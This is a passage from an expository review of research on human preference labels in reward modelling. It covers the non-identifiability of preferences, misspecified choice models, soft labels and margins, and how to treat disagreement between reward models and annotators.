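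People might achieve this by watching their own behaviour, without any insight into their reasons. So Morris and colleagues showed other participants all of one person's choices and paid them to infer the weights accurately. These observers' correlations were lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which suggests that the choosers knew something that their choices didn't reveal.

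*Parental rights or parental wrongs* reports an average correlation of only 0.39 between how important parents said a school attribute was and the weight it received in a model fitted to their school choices. But replacing the fitted weights with the parents' own stated weights would have changed only 16% of 2,828 choices. Two sets of weights can differ a lot and still favour the same school if that school is better on most of the attributes that matter.

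Differences in how these studies were run probably explain much of the conflict. Morris and colleagues told participants in advance to pay attention to how they chose, and fitted each person's weights to 100 choices. Lai and colleagues had 15 choices per person and embedded the attributes in short stories without naming them. Annotators comparing chatbot responses are closer to the participants in Lai and colleagues' study, because they read long texts and have no list of attributes.

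Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, found that annotators have recognisable ways of explaining their labels, which are faint in any single explanation but detectable across many. This consistency does not guarantee that the explanations are true, because a person could rationalise in the same way every time.

All these tests of self-knowledge used attributes that the researchers had already listed. They show how well people can weigh known features, but adding a missing feature to a model requires someone to name it. Movva and colleagues come closer to testing whether people can do this, because some Community Alignment annotators had written down why they chose a response. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, a language model judged that the explanation matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at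 random. The unmatched explanations may be vague or untrue, or they may give reasons that the features don't capture.

Participants in the email study also mentioned features that the model may be missing. In the exit survey, 28% of them mentioned whether the information they needed was available, which was not among the four attributes. In 10% of their explanations for single choices, people mentioned an existing template or earlier correspondence. Lai and colleagues didn't test whether these features improve prediction, and in HUMAINE, equally plausible features made it worse. To test them, they would need new emails that vary in both respects and weights learned from people's choices.

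## Whether choices alone can reveal the source of a disagreement

To find out why people and models disagree, most of the studies above collected something besides ordinary choices, such as repeated judgements, second thoughts or stated reasons. A developer who trains a reward model usually has only the choices. These depend on what a person wants and how they turn wants into choices, including any biases and slips, and nobody observes either. A model can be wrong about both and still fit the data because the errors can cancel, just as −3 times −4 gives the same 12 as 3 times 4. The choices alone therefore can't show whether the model is right about either one.

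### The unidentifiability argument

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that neither collecting more data nor favoring simple explanations solves this problem. If someone always picks A over B, at least three explanations fit that behavior.

| Explanation | Value of A | Value of B | Choice rule | What would help the person |
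|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational lover of A | 1 | 0 | Pick the higher value | Getting A |
| Anti-rational hater of A | −1 | 0 | Pick the lower value | Getting B |
| Mere habit | 0 | 0 | Always pick A | Neither matters |

Each explanation predicts every choice correctly, so pairwise accuracy can't distinguish between them. The difference matters only to someone who wants to use the preferences, for example to help the person who made the choices.

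Armstrong and Mindermann assume that behaviour results from applying a choice rule to preferences, and that the observer knows nothing in advance about the rule. Any preferences are then compatible with any behaviour, because some rule ignores the preferences and outputs the behaviour. Further observation can't help, because they already assume the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. They also adapt an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an assistant does, there are preferences it can't rule out under which it falls short by at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

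Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Here, an explanation consists of a rule and a set of preferences. Running the rule on the preferences produces the behaviour and takes only a little extra code, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. But a few more lines turn a program for the behaviour into any row of the table. For the rational lover, those lines assign a value of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, then pick the highest value. All three explanations are therefore about as short as an explanation can be.

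The true explanation is probably longer. It would have to include, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number influences what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann can't prove that the true explanation is longer, and call this a conjecture. Their comparison of lengths also assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen explanation the shortest.

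Another part of the argument doesn't need the conjecture. Reversing all the preferences in the true explanation, and reversing the decision rule so that it treats good as bad, leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds a few lines to the program at most. Simplicity therefore can't be used to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

Evidence other than choices might reveal the source of a disagreement. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls a bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. If she were a computer program, someone could find out which by reading the code, provided the variable names mean what they seem to mean. With a human player, someone would first have to find what corresponds to those variables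 in the brain.

### Whether weak assumptions are enough

One objection is that nobody believes in anti-rational haters, and that people infer each other's preferences every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few simple ones will be enough.

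One weak assumption is that people choose the option they value more more than half the time, and choose each option equally often when they value both equally. This rules out people who usually choose what they hate and people who choose from habit regardless of value. It still allows for slips, inattention and inconsistency, as long as these don't make the less valued option the more common choice.

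The assumption fails when most people make the same mistake. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the confident answer with the wrong date from the earlier example, but only 20% still do after someone tells them the correct date (these figures are invented). The assumption implies that people value the confident answer more when it is applied to the first set of choices, and less when it is applied to the second. A developer who trusts the second set also assumes that choices made with correct information are better evidence of what people want.

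The take-back test rests on the same assumption about which choices count, and more choices can't confirm it. Few people would object to the assumption when the mistake is a wrong date, but the test is harder to apply when people dispute what the mistake is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky of a pair of gambles on which many people break a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Whether they corrected a mistake or gave in to persuasion depends on who is right about the rule.

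So weak assumptions can establish the direction of a preference and identify plain factual errors. They are much less useful for the disagreements discussed earlier in which reviewers called a label a mistake because they would have chosen differently.

### What a split vote can reveal

Why people split on a pair is a narrower question that doesn't require knowing what anyone truly wants. Ordinary votes alone can't answer it, but Saravanan and colleagues work out which extra questions can. In their model, each person has stable probabilities of favouring A, B, or neither. If the interface forces a choice, people who favour neither pick A or B with equal probability. The table shows what two extra questions would reveal about an even split.

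| Cause of an even split | Ordinary votes | Same answer when asked again | "No preference", if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random | 50–50 | 50% | 0% |
| Two camps with firm, opposite tastes | 50–50 | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50–50 | 50% | 100% |

Asking people twice identifies the two camps, and offering a "no preference" button identifies the people who have none. A complete answer needs both.

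To handle mixtures of these causes, the researchers define three quantities for each pair. The lean, μ, is the share of votes for A minus the share for B. Lasting disagreement, τ, is the variance between people in their individual leans. The third quantity, α, is the share of responses that favour neither option. Ordinary votes determine μ but allow every combination of the other two that satisfies

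α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

Even a clear majority is consistent with a wide range of values for α, the share of people with no preference. A 70–30 vote for A has a lean of 0.4, so α can be anything up to 0.6. If α is 0.6, 60% of people have no preference and split evenly, while the other 40% prefer A. The same vote could also come from a group in which 70% firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B. A developer might want to collect more labels in the first case and offer personalised answers in the second.

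Repeated questions measure lasting disagreement through a simple formula:

disagreement between two people − disagreement of one person with themselves = τ/2

If a pair splits 60–40, two random people disagree 48% of the time. If people asked twice reverse their choice 30% of the time, the gap is 18 points, and τ is twice that, or 0.36. For this vote, τ could be at most 0.96, which would happen if nobody ever reversed their choice. Lasting differences between people therefore account for a little over a third of the variance in the votes, and the rest comes from variation within each person.

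The formula also holds for averages over many pairs. A developer could therefore estimate how much of a dataset's disagreement is lasting by repeating a small sample of questions, even though each pair has few votes. Classifying individual pairs takes far more data. For a single pair whose τ and α each lie 0.1 from the dividing line, Saravanan and colleagues' worst-case figures for 95% certainty are about 61,000 ordinary votes, 15,000 repeats and 1,000 votes with a "no preference" option. In simulations where τ and α lay further from the line, 512 ordinary votes and at most 64 of each of the other two kinds were enough, but the simulated people behaved exactly as the model assumes.

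People asked to make the same choice twice may not answer independently. Someone who remembers their first answer will repeat it, which makes lasting disagreement look larger. If people with no preference tend to click the response on the left, the preference inferred from their choices will also be wrong.

Repeating a comparison also can't distinguish a lasting mistake from a stable preference. An annotator who believes a false claim will probably choose the response that contains it both times, and so will someone who likes that response's style. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that τ can reflect different readings of the task as well as different values. When annotators choose based on a meaning that the model doesn't capture, the vote may not even split, so neither extra question would identify the reason for their choices.

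### Which errors in the choice rule are harmless

In practice, researchers assume a choice rule and accept that it is somewhat wrong. The consequences are best understood in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers what someone wants from a series of actions instead of from comparisons. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out exactly which errors in the assumed rule are harmless when data are unlimited. The optimality model assumes that people always take the best action. The Boltzmann model assumes that people are more likely to take better actions, with an adjustable amount of noise. For a single choice between two options, the Boltzmann model is the same as the Bradley–Terry model.

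The answer depends on what the inferred preferences are for. If they only need to identify the best behaviour, the Boltzmann model works whenever the person's best actions are also their most likely ones, and in general it fails otherwise. This condition is nearly the same as the weak assumption above, and the same mistakes violate it. The optimality model fails if the person makes any mistake.

If the learned preferences must also rank all the imperfect alternatives correctly, the noise estimate is the only part of the Boltzmann model that can be wrong. Suppose three responses are worth 3, 1 and 0 to someone. A chatbot that gives the best and the worst equally often is worth 1.5 on average, which is better than always giving the middle one. Now suppose the person's choices understate strong preferences, and the fitted model assigns values of 1.8, 1 and 0. It still identifies the best response,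 but it values that chatbot at 0.9 and ranks it below one that always gives the middle response. A wrong noise estimate would have multiplied all three values by the same number without changing the ranking. Developers need the full ranking because training rarely produces a perfect chatbot.

Skalse and Abate also find that none of the standard models tolerates a wrong assumption about how much people discount the future, or about how actions lead to outcomes. Their standard is strict, because the learned preferences must give exactly the right answer whatever the person wants. They expect a nearly correct discount rate to give nearly correct results. A follow-up paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), derives conditions under which the error stays below a chosen threshold.

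### When small errors stay small

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) examine how quickly inferred preferences become less accurate as the assumed rule moves away from the true one. They first show that, for any recorded set of continuous actions, such as joystick movements, they can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is almost identical to the assumed rule but whose inferred preferences are badly wrong. The construction changes the person's behaviour only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions, and real biases are unlikely to line up with the data in this way.

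Under a further condition, the error stays under control:

average squared error in the preferences ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the true and assumed rules

The divergence measures how differently the two rules distribute their choices, and c measures how sharply the choices distinguish one set of preferences from another. Because the left side is a squared error, halving the limit on the error requires cutting the divergence to a quarter. The condition requires, roughly, that once an action becomes less likely as some reward increases, it doesn't become more likely again as that reward increases further. Hong and colleagues show that this condition can fail even in a simple navigation task. It also can't hold for the internal parameters of a neural reward model, because many different settings produce the same scores.

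The researchers tested the result on ten people playing a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The only unknown was the pad's position. Many players crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, because they didn't allow properly for gravity. An algorithm that assumes they are skilled pilots will tend to estimate the pad's position wrongly. The estimate steadily improved as the researchers changed the assumption from near-perfect play towards a model of how these people actually played.

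This is encouraging for anyone trying to build better models of human error, but it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Hong and colleagues assume that the true choice rule would identify a single set of preferences. They could measure the error only because they had placed the pad themselves, and nobody has a comparable record of what annotators want from a chatbot.

### Good predictions from wrong preferences

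Without such a record, developers judge a model by its predictions. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans explain why this can mislead. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that attributes the work to enjoyment predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that accounts for the goal could reach 100%, but a few small errors about the plan would make it score worse than the wrong model. The wrong model would predict that the person would continue the boring work even after a shortcut to the goal appeared.

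Steinhardt and Evans also simulate a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. After six days, a standard model, which assumes that people choose the best action apart from random noise, gives a high probability that she doesn't care about the task. When she finishes it, the model attributes her behaviour to a lot of noise, and its estimate returns roughly to where it started. A model that allows for procrastination never gives a high probability that she doesn't care.

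In these two cases, a new situation or a few more days would expose the error. Steinhardt and Evans think the case of Bob, a long-term smoker, is harder. He would continue smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he denies the risks or expects to relapse. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour accurately across a wide range of situations, but they think it may still be false. Similarly, high accuracy on new kinds of pairs is good evidence that a preference model doesn't rely on an accidental feature, like the spoon distance in the robot experiments, but much weaker evidence that people endorse what they choose.

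### Modelling the bias explicitly

One remedy is to include the suspected biases in the model and infer them together with the preferences. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) do this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to overvalue what is immediately available. Their model divides the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd, where k is the strength of the bias. With k = 1 and steps of one day, $100 now is worth more than $110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days (3.44 against 3.23). A person who prefers to wait for the $110 will therefore switch to the $100 when day 30 arrives.

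The model distinguishes naive people, who don't foresee this change, from sophisticated people, who do. In one scenario, a naive person sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. A sophisticated person with similar tastes takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Given the route, the algorithm calculates the probability of each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, noise and bias.

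In a test with three journeys, the person ended up with doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by the long route. A model that leaves out the bias infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. The detour supports this inference because the person would have little reason to walk further to avoid the doughnut shop unless it was tempting.

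Evans and colleagues checked this conclusion against human judgement. Of 50 people who saw the same journeys, 54% thought the person preferred the café. The paper describes this as agreement with the model, but a split of 27 to 23 is easily compatible with an even division of opinion. The paper's margin of error of 7 points is too small, because a 95% margin for 50 people is about 14 points. A separate experiment gives better support. It involved 120 people who had seen the walker's earlier trips to the café and knew that the walker had accurate information. They rated temptation as the most plausible explanation of both routes. In a third experiment, people without this background more often suggested false beliefs or ordinary preferences.

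The person on the map is fictional, so there is no fact about what they preferred. The experiments show that the algorithm's assumptions resemble the ones people make about each other, which are the shared assumptions Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind.

An explicit model can detect only the biases its designers thought to include. Hong and colleagues cite work that found biases difficult to learn from behaviour without prior knowledge of them. They also cite a finding that observing an irrational person can reveal more than observing a perfectly rational one, if the type of irrationality is known. This is possible because a noisy chooser's error rate indicates how much better one option is than another, while a perfectly consistent chooser reveals only which is better.

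Applying the method to chatbot labels would be harder, because a single click has no equivalent of a detour. The developer would need data in which the suspected cause varies, for example by showing a fact-check to only some annotators.

### Training people to choose as the model assumes

The opposite remedy is to keep the model and change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They used a game in which a delivery van loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these values and then compared short clips of the van's route.

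The researchers wanted participants to follow one of two rules. Under *partial return*, people prefer the clip in which the van collects more points. Under *regret*, they prefer the clip in which the van's decisions come closer to the best possible ones. The rules give different results for a lottery winner, for example, because winning is a good outcome but buying the ticket was a bad decision.

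Some participants saw each clip's partial return or regret while they chose. Others first learned to calculate it, then made their choices in the same game or a different one. The mildest intervention changed the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". The researchers then measured how well the rule, given the true points, predicted the choices. They also trained reward models on the choices and checked how well a van guided by each would drive.

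| Intervention | Intended rule | Choices fit the rule better | Learned reward improves driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values shown | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Values shown | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | Yes | No, worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Regret | No clear change | Yes |
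| New question | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| New question | Regret | Slightly, perhaps by chance | Yes |

In most rows, better agreement with the rule goes together with a better reward model, with two exceptions. Training people to use partial return in the same game made their choices fit the rule much better but made the learned reward worse. Training them to use regret before moving to a new game improved the learned reward without changing the fit. The researchers conclude that all the training improved the learned rewards, but their partial return result contradicts this. The groups for training and rewording had only nine or ten people each, and the researchers judged the driving results from graphs without a statistical test, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

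Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the exception to an identifiability problem with partial return. One such problem is that adding 2 points to every move doesn't change any comparison between clips with the same number of moves, because both totals rise equally. But it turns a penalty of 1 point per move into a gain of 1, so the van may earn the most points by never arriving. So even if people follow the assumed rule perfectly, their choices may not determine their preferences.

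Rewording the question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game that involved chance, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage a third rule, based on how good the van's prospects were after the clip, but the clearest effect was a shift in choices towards regret.

Higher agreement after such an intervention shows that people applied the rule more closely, but not that the model has learned more about what they want. If a developer told annotators to always pick the longer response, a reward model that scores length would match every label, but the labels would contain no information about quality.

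Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoid this problem because their game gave everyone the same known goal, so they could check the learned reward against the true points. They argue that their interventions change only how people express their preferences, which is plausible in the game because the points stayed the same. With chatbot responses, telling annotators to attend to accuracy or tone could also change what they consider important, and there are no true points to reveal the change. A fairer test would be whether people who never had the annotators' training prefer the resulting chatbot.

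## Whether human labels should count as ground truth

Developers usually test a reward model by counting how often it matches human labels. They treat the labels as ground truth, so they count every mismatch as the model's error. This makes sense if the goal is to predict what people will choose, but it is harder to defend if the goal is to find out which response is better, because the annotator might have misread a response, had no preference, or preferred something that wouldn't have helped them.

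### The argument for treating labels as ground truth

The usual case for treating human labels as ground truth rests on four premises: developers need a reference to measure a model against, they aim to give people what those people prefer, people's choices show what they prefer, and labels record those choices.

Developers need a reference, but it doesn't have to be a human label. For example, they can test a program by running it. The reference can also contain errors. If random errors flip 10% of labels, a model that would score 80% against correct labels scores 74%, and one that would score 70% scores 66%. The better model still scores higher, so flawed labels can rank models even when they can't settle whether the model or the labeler is right about a particular pair. This no longer holds if the errors follow a pattern, such as labelers favoring confident answers, because a model can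 then raise its score by favoring them too.

Aiming to give people what they prefer is a value judgement. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) cite critics who would rather have affected groups deliberate about standards, or have chatbots follow written principles. The researchers expect developers to keep using preferences anyway, because annotators find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one.

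Choices are also an imperfect guide to preferences. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that 16% of users give no weight to a response's judged accuracy when they choose. Some of these users may not care about accuracy, but others who care a lot may make the same choices because they can't tell which response is accurate. The estimate also assumes that nobody prefers inaccuracy. Without that assumption, a model in which 10% of users mildly prefer the less accurate answer fits the data equally well.

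Preference labels do not always record human choices. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of research reports, derives its "ground-truth preference labels" from scores given by language models, which people then verified. Even a human label can leave out most of what people chose. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reprint a pair of summaries on which 22 annotators split 11 to 11. A dataset with one label for this pair would show a preference for whichever summary its only annotator picked.

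A human label is ground truth about what someone chose under particular conditions. Beyond that, it is only evidence, and people disagree about what it is evidence of.

### Four views of what a label is

Some developers define the target as whatever label the person gave. This is most convincing when the task is to predict choices, as with votes on Arena, but it can also be defended on principle. Election officials count a ballot as the voter marked it, even if the voter misunderstood a candidate's policies, because nobody should have the power to correct other people's votes. Choices alone also can't establish what people want beyond what they choose, so any other standard requires an assumption that someone might reject.

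An older view is that each item has one true answer and that labels are noisy readings of it. The simplest way to recover the answer is a majority vote. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene described a better method, which gives more weight to reliable annotators. It uses expectation–maximisation, like the method for finding careless users described earlier, and alternates between estimating how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake and estimating the answers. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. If the two choose A and the more reliable one chooses B, a majority vote gives A. But if their mistakes are independent and both answers were equally likely at the start, B is four times as likely as A to be correct (9 ÷ (1.5 × 1.5) = 4).

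*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out that such weighting depends on the assumed model of annotators' errors. If 40% of annotators always prefer the longer answer because they like detail, the method can treat them as always wrong and count their votes as evidence for the shorter answer.

*Perspectivism* is the view that each label is a sample from a range of legitimate opinions, so disagreement is, in Jha's summary, signal rather than noise. In the personalisation study, adding a table to a response gives it a 54% chance of being preferred by a user with average tastes, yet 42% of users prefer the version without a table, and their preference is not an error. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) makes a similar argument about mental health experts, who disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm. It argues that averaging their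 ratings produces labels that reflect no annotator's actual judgement. This is a serious problem if the experts come from schools with incompatible approaches, because the average might recommend something that none of them would do.

On the remaining view, a label is fallible evidence of what benefits the person. People often use chatbots to get something done, and they usually choose between responses before trying either, so their choice is partly a prediction of which response will work better.

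| View of the label | What to train on | How to score a model | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target by definition | Every label as given | Accuracy on new labels, compared with the ceiling | A wrong prediction by the model, never a label |
| A noisy reading of one true answer | The estimated true answer | Accuracy against that answer | Any departure from the answer, by a model or a person |
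| One draw from a spread of views | All the votes, or their shares | How close the predicted shares are to the real ones | A wrong share, or a vote cast by mistake, but not a minority view |
| Fallible evidence of benefit | Outcomes if available, otherwise labels | How well people do with the response it picks | Picking the less beneficial response, by a model or a person |

The same prediction can be judged very differently under these views. Suppose 70% of people choose A and a reward model gives A a probability of 0.9. If each label is the target, the model is right 70% of the time, which is the best possible. If A is the true answer, the model is right and 30% of people are wrong. To a perspectivist, the model overstates the support for A by 20 points. Its average loss, the negative log-probability of each person's choice, is 0.76, which is worse than the 0.69 from always predicting an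 even split or the 0.61 from predicting 70%. If B would help people more, both the model and most of the people are wrong.

Whether human labels should count as ground truth depends on the task. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, adopt a scale that runs from observable facts, such as how often the name "Susan" appears in a document, to judgements that draw on personal beliefs, such as whether a text is sexist. At the factual end, disagreement means someone made a mistake. At the other end, there is no single correct label. Kraus and Kroll still reject the view that every label is equally valid, because people can click the wrong button.

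They also warn against using detailed rules to force agreement. In one study they recount, researchers defined television violence so precisely that annotators agreed closely, but the labels put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have accepted.

An overall preference label for chatbot responses combines judgments of fact and taste. If someone asks when a bridge opened, the date has one true answer, but the best tone for the reply is a matter of taste. Asking annotators about the two individually only partly separates them. Hosking and colleagues found that annotators reported more factual errors in responses that belonged to a different prompt, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the prompt. A poor overall impression apparently made the facts seem wrong.

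### When people prefer what does not help them

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested whether people choose what helps them. They had language models write two step-by-step plans for each of 300 maths and trivia questions. Participants saw both plans, picked the one they expected to help them answer more quickly and accurately, and then received one of the two at random. The 126 participants made 5,584 comparisons and carried out 4,388 plans. The researchers used participants' accuracy and speed to estimate which plan in each pair was more helpful, adjusting for differences in skill.

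The plan that most people preferred was also the more helpful one for 52% of maths questions and 56% of trivia questions. Six reward models were about as bad at identifying the more helpful plan, with accuracies of 51% to 60%. They were mostly better at predicting which plan people preferred, with accuracies of 53% to 67%.

These figures probably understate how well people choose. Only about seven people carried out each plan, so the estimate of which plan is more helpful is noisy. If 75% of people succeed with one plan and 65% with the other, then with seven people each, the better plan comes out ahead on accuracy alone only about two thirds of the time. Even someone who always recognised the better plan would seem to be wrong on about a third of the pairs. Using speed as well makes the estimate more reliable, but the paper doesn't report the highest agreement possible.

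A second comparison largely avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on knowing which plan in each pair was better. Participants received a plan at random, so Balepur and colleagues could compare people who got the plan they had picked with people who got the other one. The two groups' accuracy and speed were mostly about the same. This result also rules out the explanation that people choose well for themselves but differ in what helps them.

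People can sensibly prefer a plan that turns out to work less well. One maths question asks how many three-pointers a basketball player averaged, given her total points over 15 games and her other shots per game. Most people preferred the plan that works with totals and divides at the end to the one that works per game from the start. Only 30% of those who used the preferred plan answered correctly at the first attempt, while everyone who used the other plan got it right. Most of the 100 failed attempts the researchers examined came from carrying out a correct step badly. People would have struggled to foresee such failures by reading the plan.

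An earlier study, *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024), found something similar with 45 students learning vocabulary from flashcards. When a student got a word wrong, the app showed one of two memory aids. In 41% of 59 pairs, the aid that students picked as more helpful was also the one that took fewer attempts to work. With so few pairs, this is compatible with guessing, so it doesn't show that students tend to pick the worse aid. A student's rating of an aid also barely correlated with how many attempts that student then needed (−0.06).

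In both studies, people predicted what would help them, and many would presumably take back a wrong prediction after seeing the result. Those choices would then be user errors, although nobody was careless. The findings apply most directly to instructions, explanations and advice, and much less to jokes or poems, where enjoying the response is most of the benefit.

Writing style can widen the gap between what people choose and what benefits them. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive a response seemed and how highly people rated its quality. This doesn't prove a bias, because assertive responses might be better, or good ones might seem more assertive. But, as noted earlier, annotators missed more factual errors in assertive text, and factual errors lowered overall ratings much less than refusals did. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) lists further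 research in which people gave higher ratings to responses that agreed with the user, and in which models trained or prompted to imitate human judgement favoured longer responses. A reward model that learns these tendencies will match human labels better, but the responses it favours may be worse for people.

### Soft labels and margins

If a label is one draw from a spread of views, a developer can train on the whole spread. A *soft label* gives the share p of annotators who chose A, and the loss becomes

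loss = −[p log P(A over B) + (1 − p) log P(B over A)]

The loss is smallest when the predicted probability that people prefer A equals p, the share of votes for A. For a 70–30 split, the best score difference is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If the developer replaces the votes with a majority label for A, a larger difference always lowers the loss, so training pushes the model towards certainty on a pair people disagree about.

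Single votes avoid this problem on average. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) notes that drawing one annotator's vote at random in each round of training has the same expected objective as using the soft label. If 70% of the draws favour A, they pull the model towards a probability of 0.7 for A. One label per pair is therefore a noisier version of the same information, whereas majority voting discards the disagreement.

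A soft label records the share of voters who preferred each response, so its quality depends on who voted. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) both train on soft labels, but in some of their datasets the voters are reward models. A 70–30 split among reward models isn't evidence that people would split the same way.

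Padmakumar and colleagues also estimated disagreement with a language model, because paying people to label existing datasets again would be too expensive. They had Llama-3 70B judge each training pair ten times and turned the votes into a *margin*, which is 0 for a 5–5 split and 1 for a unanimous vote. An 8–2 vote gives (8 − 5)/5 = 0.6. The loss then requires the chosen response to lead by more when the vote is clearer:

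loss = −log P, where P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − margin)))

With a score lead of 1, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.51 with a margin of 0.6. Adding the margin also makes training push the scores apart about one and a half times as hard.

The researchers tested the method on 150 pairs. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. On prompts with several acceptable answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On prompts with one correct answer, it barely changed (0.802 and 0.799). The gain is small for a sample of 106 pairs, and the human figures are the annotators' guesses about a population rather than actual votes. The comparison model was an existing release instead of a copy retrained without the margin, so retraining alone may account for some of the improvement.

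### Whether to train only on agreed pairs

Labels on pairs where annotators agree are the most likely to be right, but they may also be the least useful for training a model. Someone who regards labels as noisy measurements of a true answer might therefore lose useful data by keeping only those pairs. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information that one choice provides about the score difference is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the share of people who choose the more popular option. This value is 0.25 for an evenly split pair and 0.0475 for a pair with 95% agreement, so a vote on the evenly split pair is about five times as informative.

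Training on comparisons with a mix of human agreement levels seems to work best in practice. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 summary comparisons. The mixed set gave the highest accuracy, and the set with the lowest agreement clearly gave the worst. The model trained on the pairs with the most agreement was good at judging whether a summary matched its source. However, it was worse than the model trained on the mixed set at judging coherence and relevance, which experts and non-experts often disagree about. The test pairs were a random sample with mixed agreement, which may have favoured training on a similar mixture.

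Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues got a similar result with simulated walking robots in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024). They had fifty people judge each pair of behaviours, then trained robots on 100 pairs chosen in different ways. A score of 1 means a robot did as well as one trained on the true reward.

| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
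|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Only 173 of the 200 pairs were usable, so 27 appear in both the highest and lowest groups. The real difference between agreed and contested pairs may therefore be larger than it looks. But both groups did worse than random pairs on standing and walking.

The same study found that human labels were sometimes better to train on than labels computed from the true reward. After the first round of feedback, robots trained on human labels scored higher on all three tasks (0.87 against 0.69 for walking), although the human labels matched the computed ones only 58% to 75% of the time. Early in training, when most behaviours are close to random, people could call two useless attempts equal, while the computed labels always ranked one above the other. Later, when the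 behaviours had improved and the differences between them were smaller, the computed labels worked better.

Some evidence supports preferring clear pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) divided a dataset into three groups by the difference between the scores a language model gave the two responses in each pair. Ordinary direct preference optimisation worked best on the group with the largest differences. Yet *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports that performance fell sharply when its researchers dropped the closest 90% of pairs, though the much smaller dataset could by itself explain the fall. Both studies measured closeness by automatic scores, and people don't necessarily disagree about pairs with similar scores.

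### When a model contradicts a label

When a reward model contradicts a human label, a developer can have other people judge the pair of responses, ask the original labeler about the choice, or check what happens when someone uses each response.

Fresh annotators should work blind, without seeing the label or the model's prediction, or they may defer to one of them. This works well when the item contains the evidence needed to decide. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a team member blindly reviewed items from several benchmarks on which at least one of two judge models had contradicted the label. HaluEval tests whether evidence supports an answer. Both models had contradicted the label on 26 of the reviewed HaluEval items, and in 24 of these the evidence didn't support the label. Preference pairs were harder to judge. On 29 RewardBench pairs where the two models disagreed,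 the reviewer sided with one model on 17 and the other on 5, and couldn't decide on 7.

Reviewing only disputed items makes models look better than they are. If a label is wrong and both models agree with it, nobody checks it, so the review finds wrong labels that lowered the models' scores but misses most of those that raised them. The team also checked 20 undisputed items as controls, but they would need a larger random sample to estimate how many shared errors remain.

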